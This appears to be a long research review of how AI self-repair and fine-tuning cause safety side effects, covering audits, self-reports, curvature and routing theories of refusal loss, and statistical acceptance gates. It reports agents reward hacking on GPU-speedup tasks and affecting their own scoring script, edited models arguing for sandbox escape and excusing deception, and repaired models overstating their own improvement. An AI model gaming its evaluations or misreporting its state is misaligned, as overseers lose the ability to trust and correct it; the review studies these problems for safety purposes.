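None of these agents trained its own weights. The repairs of small models resembled self-repair in that 74% of the methods trained the model partly on its own output. The flawed model supplied much of the text, while a stronger model designed the training and an independent program scored the result. A model doing all three jobs could be lenient towards its own work or inflate its own grades, and delegated repair mostly avoids both problems. Models from one family serving as researcher, reviewer and judge could still share blind spots.

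*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to self-repair. Over eight days, a system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code, including its prompts, memory and search strategy, and kept the seven that improved the agent's results on hidden data. The weights of the model running the agent stayed the same.

The researchers then checked for a side effect on a kind of task they hadn't used to choose the rewrites. The agent had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and a speedup counted as reward hacking if it appeared in an isolated test but didn't carry over to real use. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%. The difference is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, so it is probably real but far from certain.

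This would be a welcome side effect, but its cause is unclear. One rewrite added to every code-writing prompt a reminder that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were better. The agent may have cheated less because of that reminder, in which case the improvement might disappear if the reminder were removed.

The final agent also contained a patch for a scoring script that had crashed on every case whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the script instead of exploiting it. The patch was reasonable, but it probably raised the agent's own score, so it is weak evidence of how the system would act if honesty lowered its score. The patch also shows that the agent could affect its own evaluation.

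In most of the work, a fixed agent designed by people proposed the rewrites. In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared that agent with one that had the same code as the agent being rewritten. Over three runs each, the average grades were 0.782 with the human-designed editor and 0.780 with the self-editing one, which is no clear difference in how well the repair worked. This is the closest these studies come to comparing self-repair with repair by a different agent. The researchers did not report reward hacking for those runs, so the comparison does not show whether self-editing has different side effects.

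## Audits that search for unexpected changes

The agents that repaired other models worked towards tests that people had written in advance, and those tests can't reveal a change that nobody thought to look for. For example, a repair meant to correct a few facts, such as a date of birth, might also make a model more willing to excuse deception, but few people would think to test its honesty afterwards.

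An audit can miss a change even when it includes the right question. Many tests reduce each answer to yes or no. If the old and new models both answer "no" when asked whether they would deceive someone, they get the same score, even if the new one goes on to list exceptions. Averaging can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, Kaplan found that harmful training lowered the rate of good answers about self-interest by roughly 18 points, yet the overall score did not change. If seven scores count equally, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by only 2.6 points, which chance or small rises in the other scores can offset.

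### Describing a difference, then testing it

Auditors can instead compare a model's answers from before and after a change, then decide what to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method needs only the two versions of the model, so it would work for any repair, though they did not study self-repair.

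The audits start with a large set of questions grouped by topic. The main set has 135 topics, each a personality trait or opinion with 1,000 statements. Under the same settings, both models say in their own words whether they would make each statement. GPT-5 then reads 20 answers from each model on one topic and describes how their content differs. At this stage the description is only a guess, because a reader asked to find a difference between two sets of texts will usually find one.

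The next step is a blind test. A second language model, from the Qwen family, reads the description together with a new question and one answer to it, without knowing which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old model rather than the new one. GPT-5 saw none of these questions when it wrote the description. The result is an AUROC, here the probability that a random answer from the old model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the new one. Guessing again gives 0.5, with a standard error of about

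1/√(3N)

where N is the number of answers judged. With 200 answers, the standard error is 0.041.

Testing 135 descriptions creates a further problem. If the two models were identical and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about seven descriptions would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They sort the p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no difference) from smallest to largest, and find the largest i for which

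p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) × q

The auditors rank the M descriptions they test from smallest p-value to largest. They find the last one whose p-value is no more than its rank times q/M, where q is the share of false discoveries they will tolerate, 5%. They accept that description and every one with a smaller p-value. With 135 tests, a single discovery would need a p-value below 0.0004, but if 41 descriptions pass, the weakest needs only a p-value below about 0.015. The correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries to about 5%, so two of those 41 could easily be wrong.

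The whole procedure costs about nine cents per description, so money is not a serious obstacle to running it after every repair.

### Recovering planted changes

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds real changes by telling a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in music or a desire for power, and comparing it with an ordinary copy. They did this for 36 personas, four times each. The method recovered the persona in every run, even though they ignored the matching topic. On average, the descriptions from 65% of the other 35 topics named the trait.

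The test was fairly easy. Telling a model to play a part changes its answers more than most repairs would, and Pope and colleagues chose personas that show up in open-ended text. A run also counted as a success if another language model judged that even one description matched. That model agreed with two human raters on 83% and 77% of a sample, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, so a few matches were probably mistakes.

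An open-ended audit doesn't need a list of predicted changes, but it still needs questions that elicit the changes. The personas that were hardest to recover show this most clearly. Opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in the descriptions for only 10% of the other topics, probably because the model resisted adopting that persona. Support for gun rights appeared in fewer than half, because it showed only when a question touched on related subjects.

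### What reasoning training and factual edits changed

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three real changes. In reasoning distillation, a Llama model had learned to imitate step-by-step reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In factual editing, they altered ten facts directly in the weights of another Llama model, for example changing Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana. The third model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many differences passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

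| Change to the model | Traits and opinions (of 135) | Sentence completion (of 50) | Common misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The zero result is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't find differences in every comparison. The main change in the model that had forgotten Harry Potter was that it completed sentences about real people and groups more vaguely and less accurately.

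After reasoning distillation, the model rejected harm more consistently and was more supportive of human supervision. Yong and Bach found that reasoning training makes models comply with harmful requests, but their models had refused nearly all such requests beforehand. The Llama model here was apparently a base model that had not been trained as an assistant. Before distillation, it sometimes produced slurs and often wandered off the subject, so almost any training on careful text would have made it look better behaved.

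The ten factual edits had odder effects. The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, which fits edits that mentioned places such as Tirana and Tajikistan. It also turned personal questions into psychological questionnaires. More seriously, it endorsed dominance more often and was more willing to justify harm or deception. The original model treated a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model safely) as a technical precaution, while the edited one described it as imprisonment and argued more often for escape. When the same questions were put in the standard yes-or-no form, the probability of answering "yes" moved by an average of only 1.5 percentage points across the 135 topics.

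This ethical change is worth investigating but not established. The sandbox description had an AUROC of only 0.584, about two standard errors above chance, and it did no better than chance on questions from other topics. The descriptions also combine several differences, so a judge could recognise the edited model by its questionnaires and confirm a description that also mentions deception. Nobody tested the ethical part separately. When Pope and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with either of two other models, the number of confirmed differences after the edits also fell by roughly half, while the number after reasoning distillation changed much less.

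The audit would also miss rare failures. It compares typical answers of at most about a paragraph, each given in response to a single question. A model that behaves badly once in a thousand conversations, or only under attack, would probably pass.

Researchers had already suspected that factual edits could affect safety. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of applying edits one after another to small, older models, including Llama 2 7B. Most editing methods left general ability intact for about 20 edits, but after 10,000 the models replied to everything with blank or random text. Safety weakened somewhat after only dozens of edits, even in models trained to follow instructions. However, the safety tests measured whether models could avoid common misconceptions and recognise toxic statements, not whether they refused harmful requests.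 Those skills depend partly on general ability, which was also declining. Many of the safety scores even improved again at 100 edits, which suggests that the tests no longer measured safety well.

### Measuring a suspected change

Once an audit has suggested a change, a narrower test can measure it. Kaplan treats such a test as a laboratory instrument, which should read zero when nothing has changed and respond to changes of known size. Kaplan checked the zero reading by repeatedly testing unchanged models, and checked the response by varying the share of subtly harmful answers in the medical training from none to all. The comparison model received the same amount of training, on correct answers, so the difference between the two reflects the harmful content rather than training in general.

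The 180 questions about self-interest came in 30 groups of six paraphrases, so Kaplan counts each group as one piece of independent evidence. The smallest detectable drift is the change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On these questions, it was about three points for Qwen with reasoning on, but between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For refusals of harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, it was between 11 and 23 points, so a seven-point fall like the one in the invented example would usually go unnoticed.

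The table shows the drop in good answers about self-interest, in percentage points. The last row shows power-seeking, measured from Qwen's internal activations, as a share of its full shift.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | 19 | 27 | 31 |
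| Qwen's internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The contrast between reasoning on and off, already described for the 75% model, is clear from 50% upwards. At 75% harmful, as few as about 256 fragments of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with a row of dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, though that effect is less certain. The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions, because its reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers. Whatever the cause, anyone checking a repaired model should test it with reasoning both on and off, since many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

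Reading the activations does not avoid this problem, because they also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice did not make the model's behaviour worse, but it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content that was then added. An alarm based on that reading would therefore go off after many harmless repairs, unless the developer compared the result with the effect of an equal amount of harmless training.

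Kaplan's approach to choosing dispositions is also a good model for following up an open-ended audit. After two of the seven dispositions stood out in the preliminary run, Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from those questions. The 18-point drop shrank to 12 points on the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal, because an effect that stands out among several was probably inflated by chance.

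### Tracing values through training

A comparison of the first and last versions of a model shows what changed, but not when. To find out when stances shift, Bhatia and colleagues used two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of a stance between two points t and t′,

M = v(t′) − v(t)

where v is the average probability that an answer on some topic supports, opposes or stays neutral. Drift time is the fraction of the training that passes before this probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

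They began with raw models and first trained them to imitate example answers. This stage largely set the models' stances, often very quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, raised the share of neutral answers by only one point and that of supportive answers by 15. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, so the model had apparently learned its neutral stance from them.

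The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues report that it usually changed stances little, because the better and worse answers in standard collections tend to express the same values. However, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When they built pairs of answers that expressed different values, preference training could reshape the model's stances, and the outcome depended on the method.

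These experiments suggest a check that takes little effort. Before training a model on corrected answers, developers can compare the stances in the corrections with those in the model's current answers. Before a repair that ranks answers, they can check whether the preferred and rejected answers differ in anything besides the flaw. Testing at several points during training also helps, because stopping a little earlier won't much reduce a side effect that is complete after a tenth of the training.

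### Asking the model whether it has changed

Some evidence for models' self-reports is encouraging, despite the reasons to distrust them, but it does not support using them to check repairs. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then tried to reverse the damage by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

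At each stage, the researchers measured harm with 320 provocative prompts, keeping the worst of ten answers to each. They also asked the models to rate themselves, for example as honest or dishonest. Some of these questions were indirect. In one type, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. Across 15 versions, the self-ratings and the measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean both ranked the versions in the same order. Because the models saw no examples of their own behaviour, this correlation indicates that they had some information about how they had changed.

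The self-ratings were least reliable after the repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harm fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of the drop in measured harm came from the largest model, which fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The averages imply that the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, so they remained nearly as harmful as before but described themselves as much better. The two scales measure different things, so equal scores wouldn't mean equal harm, but self-rated harm clearly fell further than measured harm. The two smaller models would have falsely reassured a developer who asked them whether the repair had worked.

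Vaugrante and colleagues recommend using self-reports only to supplement behavioural tests. They note that a model may learn to call itself harmful without really examining itself, and that a model with a reason to deceive could misreport what it knows. A repaired model that suddenly describes itself as dishonest therefore seems worth investigating, but a good self-rating is only weak evidence that the repair did no harm.

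Training might make self-reports more accurate. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model that also learns to act as an observer, answering questions about how it behaves as an assistant. During training, the researchers check its answers against samples of what the assistant actually does. They also compare it with observers built from other models. This control is important because the evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves is mixed. One earlier experiment found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but a later one found that training in self-prediction doesn't always give them this advantage.

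Repairing the assistant could also change an observer that shares its weights. Building the observer from a version of the weights saved before the repair would keep it fixed, but it might then describe the old behaviour instead of the new. In either case, developers would have to check the observer's descriptions against the repaired model's behaviour before trusting them.

### Why comparing public releases can't identify the cause

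Outsiders usually can't obtain the versions of a model from just before and after a repair, so they compare public releases. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models, and later their successors, with the same 726 attacks, half of which included images. People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated how harmful it was. All of the models tested have since been superseded.

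| Earlier release → later release | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% |

Different groups of people rated the earlier and later releases, and a stricter group would find more harm in identical answers. If the later raters were stricter, that could have exaggerated the two increases and made the two decreases look smaller. It can't explain the whole table, because stricter rating would have raised all four rates. The later GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer flat refusals, so part of their increase may have come from attempting more answers.

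Even a perfect measurement would not show why the rates changed. The successors differ in training data, safety training and sometimes size, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the changes to any of these. Separating the effect of self-repair from the effects of other differences would require comparing versions of the same model with and without the repair, and only the company is likely to have both.

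A model can change while keeping its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, from product drift, in which another model takes over the name or the old one disappears. In both cases an earlier audit may no longer apply, and auditors can't tell this from its results. Kaplan recounts that researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They could tell that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter.

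### Repairs that spread too little

A broad audit can also reveal that a repair has fixed less than its target score suggests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied older Claude models that misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training the models on situations closely resembling the test improved their test scores but not their behaviour in separate audits.

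Less direct training carried over better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour on the test, even though the test put the model in the dilemma itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

This is a problem for self-repair because a model that corrects its own failures will naturally train on cases that resemble them, which is the approach that transferred worst here. Broader training may fix more of the flaw, but it also creates more opportunities for other changes. The separate audit therefore has to test for the flaw in unfamiliar settings and check unrelated behaviour.

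## Mathematical accounts of why a narrow update spreads

Training on corrected arithmetic changes weights that a model's refusals also depend on, and nothing in the calculation of those changes preserves the refusals. Two proposed explanations from 2026 address why refusals so often weaken even though the training data is harmless. The first concerns the path the weights take during training, and the second concerns which part of the network fails.

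### Slope and curvature

Let θ stand for all the weights, Δ for the change that a repair makes to them, and P for a protected score. If the change is small,

P(θ + Δ) − P(θ) ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the score P, which lists how fast P changes as each weight increases, and g·Δ is the first-order term. The matrix H records how fast those rates change as the weights change, and ½ΔᵀHΔ is the curvature term. The formula requires a smooth score, but a refusal rate jumps when a single answer flips, so researchers usually use the average log-probability of safe answers instead.

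Suppose a repair moves the weights 0.1 units in a direction where the score has a slope of −2 and a curvature of −40. The slope contributes −0.2 and the curvature contributes ½ × (−40) × 0.1² = −0.2, so the score falls by 0.4. With a step half as long, the slope contributes −0.1 and the curvature −0.05, because the curvature term shrinks with the square of the step.

An update Δ is orthogonal to g if g·Δ = 0. The score then has no first-order change, and only the curvature term remains. In a large model, a random update is typically close to orthogonal to g. On average, a random update to n weights puts a fraction d/n of its squared length into any d chosen directions, so with 1,000 safety-relevant directions and a billion weights, the fraction is one millionth. If training on an unrelated task were like a random step, its side effects would be negligible.

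### The fourth-power argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this promise fails as training continues. They assume that the model starts out as good as it can be on the safety data, so the slope g is zero in every direction. The loss of safety is then about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Updates therefore need to avoid the directions in which F is large.

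Let L be the loss on the new task, so that training moves the weights along −∇L, and let Π keep only the part of a movement that lies in the steep directions. Springer and colleagues call their three conditions together the alignment instability condition:

1. Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. F has d directions with a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the others add up to at most ε.
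2. Training starts out almost orthogonal to them, so ‖Π∇L‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the new task bends the path towards them, so ‖F^½ Π ∇²L ∇L‖ ≥ γ.

The product ∇²L ∇L in the third condition is the acceleration of the weights, or how quickly the direction and speed of training change.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let y be a weight that improves the new task and x one that affects only safety at first, and let L = −y − cxy. At the start both are zero, and training increases y at speed 1 and leaves x alone. But the speed of x is cy, so as y grows in proportion to time t, x begins to move at speed ct. This is a constant sideways acceleration c, and it produces a displacement of

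x ≈ ½ct²

If the safety loss is ½λx², it grows as

½λ(½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 8 and c = 1, the loss is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 2⁴ = 16. Time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so doubling either has the same effect. A loss that grows this way is almost undetectable at first and then seems to appear suddenly.

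### Problems with the proof

The two-weight example is sound, but the general proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error term that may be as large as a constant times t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01), so the bound can fall below zero, where it is uninformative. The example avoids this problem because its safety loss depends only on x. The general proof would also need to assume that the error term stays smaller than t⁴.

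The law also doesn't describe the very beginning of training. The second condition allows a small sideways speed ε, which adds εt to the displacement. With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, εt is the larger part of the displacement until t = 0.02. While εt dominates, the loss grows with t², so doubling the time multiplies the loss by about four.

Two errors affect the constants. The stated law is proportional to λγ²t⁴, but the proof gives γ²t⁴, which is correct because γ already includes the steepness of F. An appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training and requires γ to exceed ρ, a measure of the rotation. The requirement should be that γ exceeds 2ρ, because the appendix's formula subtracts ρt² from ½γt².

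Even a repaired proof would cover only the early part of an idealised training run, with infinitely small steps and no random batches. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks for five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common again. Some of this change came from the measurement, because models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of those letters unsafe. Still, the later fall in harmful answers is inconsistent with a loss of safety that grows with the fourth power of time throughout training.

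Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on two small models and confirmed that F is steep in only a few directions. They also computed ΔᵀFΔ for models trained on seven datasets. When all the weights were trainable, it was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, except for a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that other researchers had identified as damaging. The relationship was unclear with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These results support the curvature term, but the team did not measure γ or track the loss over time, so the acceleration and the fourth power remain untested.

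The results also don't support the claim that degradation is inevitable. After full training on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3 1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the same problems with LoRA, went from 1.11 to 1.10. Both results could fit the theory if γ were much smaller for Llama, but someone would have to measure it.

### The routing account

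Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose that harmless training disrupts the late layers that turn a model's recognition of harm into a refusal, while leaving the recognition itself largely intact. They gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training until no harmful request in their test succeeded, then trained them on 100 ordinary instructions. Afterward, between 60% and 86% of the harmful requests succeeded.

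To find where the change had occurred, they measured the steepest curvature in each block of the Llama network. In one component of the final layer, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in a model trained on science questions. The lost refusals may partly explain the 11.2-fold rise, because the measurement uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse and grows when it is less certain.

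They also decoded the model's state at each intermediate layer as if it came from the final layer. After the harmless training, words of refusal still gained support through the later layers, but words of compliance gained more. Replacing the final layer's state with the one from the safer model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. Almost no computation follows the final layer, so this swap nearly amounts to copying the safer model's first word. The smaller effect of swaps in earlier layers is more informative than the 96.9% figure.

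Ten safety examples brought successful attacks back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 instructions. Starting each answer with words such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate in one Llama version from 59.6% to 2.1%. This fits the idea that the model still recognises harm, as does Yong and Bach's finding that some models labelled requests unsafe and fulfilled them anyway. But an apology also makes refusal the natural continuation, whatever the request, and ten refusals might teach a model to decline indiscriminately. Testing the recovered models on harmless requests would distinguish these explanations.

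Besides damaging refusals, the same 100 examples lowered the Llama models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 14 to 16 points and the Qwen models' scores by three to five.

The routing account may not extend to guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful and have no separate refusal to produce. In these models, fine-tuning puts the recognition of harm itself at risk. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies how fine-tuning makes them fail.

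### Where the two accounts meet

Both accounts start from the approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ. In both, safety depends on relatively few steep directions, and training examples can damage it even if they don't oppose it at the outset. Guo and colleagues chose 100 instructions whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. In one Llama version this reduced successful attacks from 83% to 54%, but safety still collapsed. With a different selection method and Llama version, the chosen examples did slightly more damage than random ones.

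Both accounts could be true, since a path that bends towards sensitive directions might do most of its damage in the late layers. Nobody has shown this. Guo and colleagues didn't measure the acceleration, and Springer and colleagues didn't check whether their models still recognised harm. Tracking sideways movement in each layer at many points in one training run would test the connection.

Neither account depends on who wrote the training data. The equations contain only the gradients that the data produces, and the experiments used ready-made datasets. Whether a model wrote its own corrections would matter only if they changed the weights differently from someone else's. The accounts also don't cover repairs to a system prompt or memory, where the weight change Δ is zero. For example, SE-Agent's refusals fell after it gained a memory of past work, even though its weights had not changed.

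### Restricting the direction of an update

Springer and colleagues conclude that removing the sensitive part of an update protects only temporarily, unless developers keep recalculating which directions are sensitive. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it describes training that starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions but isn't kept that way. If developers remove the sensitive part at every step, x in the two-weight example never moves. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions themselves change.

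One of the methods they criticise has held up well with a fixed restriction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, collect the inputs X that reach each layer when the model reads a sample of harmful prompts. They then construct a matrix N for which NX = 0 and multiply every update by it. A layer with weights W produces

(W + ΔN)X = WX

so its output on those prompts stays the same however large Δ becomes. In a test on Llama 2 7B, with a tenth of the training examples harmful, 3.6% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe with the restriction and 52% without it. In a separate test, protection lasted through eight passes over the data, while the unrestricted model deteriorated after six or seven. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also computes its restriction once and applies it throughout, together with a constraint on the model's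 internal states.

The guarantee covers only the sampled prompts. When the sample had 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers to other harmful prompts were unsafe, and the rate fell to between 4% and 6% once the sample exceeded about 220. A request unlike any in the sample could still get an unsafe answer.

Other restrictions assume that safety has directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models by comparing weights before and after safety training. Removing these directions from later updates reduced the models' harmfulness and usefulness together. Updates from useful and harmful training often overlapped more with each other than either did with the update from safety training. These findings are compatible with the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose method holds outputs constant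 on particular prompts and doesn't need to isolate safety in general.

Freezing individual weights has a similar weakness, because safety is spread over many of them. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the most safety-relevant weights in a Llama 2 model before training it on another task. Attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time with nothing frozen, 34.0% with a tenth of the weights frozen and 18.4% with half frozen. They then described the same weights in new coordinates, each a combination of many weights that follows a pattern in the model's response to harmful prompts. Freezing a tenth of these coordinates reduced the rate to 14.7%. On the chat version, freezing the new coordinates helped less, lowering the rate from 9.2% to 6.9% and the mathematics score by 1.4 points.

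It is hard to predict how much limiting an update's spread will weaken the repair itself. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which corrects an update after training by projecting parts of it onto the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training. They compared the most accurate version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model corrected with SafeLoRA to the most accurate uncorrected version. On school mathematics, harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.2% with SafeLoRA, and accuracy barely changed. On science questions, harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7% and accuracy fell by four points.

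### Restricting its size

Both accounts are reasons to keep updates small. If the fourth-power law holds, halving the training time cuts the side effect to a sixteenth but may cut the repair's progress by only about half. Guo and colleagues compared full training with LoRA and with ASAM, which looks for solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded against models that had previously refused them all.

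| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |

LoRA helped most, but its protection weakened as the training grew. Full training did nearly all its damage within the first 100 examples, so it would have had to stop before then to avoid much of the harm. On the routing account, adding a few refusals to the training data should also help, as fifty safety examples did in Yong and Bach's experiment. A restricted update still has to pass the same acceptance tests as any other.

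## Statistical limits on accepting a model's own changes

The strictest acceptance gate would require a mathematical proof that a change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with such a gate. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which scores how well it meets its designers' goal. It then searches for proofs and rewrites any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite would be useful. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. According to *2006* (2007), a rewrite may destroy the part of the program that searches for proofs.

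Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a language model. The axioms would have to describe both how billions of weights determine the model's answers and what people do with those answers. A proof would also cover only the goal stated in the axioms. If that goal were to make fewer reasoning errors, the program could prove that a rewrite helps and still lose its refusals by adopting it.

### A shrinking error budget

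*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. A model may use any method to generate a change and may try it on development data. The system then freezes the old and new versions, fixes the test's permitted error rate, and compares the versions on fresh data. It adopts the change only if the test finds an improvement.

A 5% error rate is reasonable for one test but not for many. Twenty independent tests of worthless edits would approve at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a single total risk δ among all the tests. In their original version, edit number k gets the share

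α_k = 6δ/(π²k²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares never add up to more than δ, however many edits there are. With a total risk of 5%, the permitted error rate is 3.04% for the test of the first edit and 0.03% for the test of the tenth. Every edit that reaches the final test uses up a share, even if it fails.

Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. The proof adds up the tests' error rates, so the tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. The model must also be unable to alter the test data, the scoring or the record of the budget, whereas a Gödel machine can alter its own gate for accepting changes.

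The experiments give the method weaker support than the proof does. In one, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks, it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The full gate made no such mistakes but needed about nine times as many evaluations. A gate with a constant 5% error rate for each edit also made none, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations than the full gate. In a second simulation, the shrinking budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were edits with no effect, and it rejected enough good edits to end with lower scores.

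Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training an image classifier. The gate accepted a change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points and rejected a second change whose small gain disappeared on fresh test draws. This shows that the procedure can run, but two decisions are too few to estimate its error rate.

### Testing that refusals have not fallen

The guarantee covers only the score that the gate receives. If that score counts reasoning errors, a model could stop refusing harmful requests without violating the guarantee. Each protected property therefore needs its own test, and open-ended audits are needed because properties that nobody has listed have no test.

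A repair doesn't have to improve a protected property such as refusals, only leave it roughly as it was. Finding no significant fall is not enough to show this, because a small test can easily miss a large fall. A non-inferiority test instead tries to rule out any fall larger than a chosen margin.

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and its developers want to rule out a fall of more than one point. They accept a 5% chance of passing a model that has fallen by the full point, and want an 80% chance of passing one that hasn't changed. The number of prompts for each version is

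n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the refusal rate, d is the margin, and z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the standard normal values for 5% error and 80% power. The result is 2.487² × 0.095/0.0001, or about 5,900 independent prompts per version. With that many prompts, the new version passes if its measured refusal rate is no more than about a third of a percentage point below the old version's.

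With only 400 prompts, the new version would have to score 1.5 points higher than the old one to pass, and an unchanged model would pass only about one time in six. About 2,500 prompts are enough if both versions get the same ones and their answers differ on 4% of them.

A shrinking error budget raises the requirement again. The figures in the table are based on the same one-point margin and 80% power, but with Wu and colleagues' shares of a 5% total risk.

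| Edit tested | Permitted error | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 7,000 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 10,200 |
| 5th | 0.12% | 14,300 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 17,300 |
| 20th | 0.008% | 20,400 |

The number of requests needed for each test starts high and grows slowly after the first few edits. HarmBench, with 400 requests, is far too small for any of these tests. SALAD-Bench, with more than 21,000, would be just large enough if its requests are varied enough to count as independent. Developers could draw prompts at random from one such pool for every test, because Wu and colleagues prove that fresh draws keep the test valid. The conclusion would then apply only to requests in that pool.

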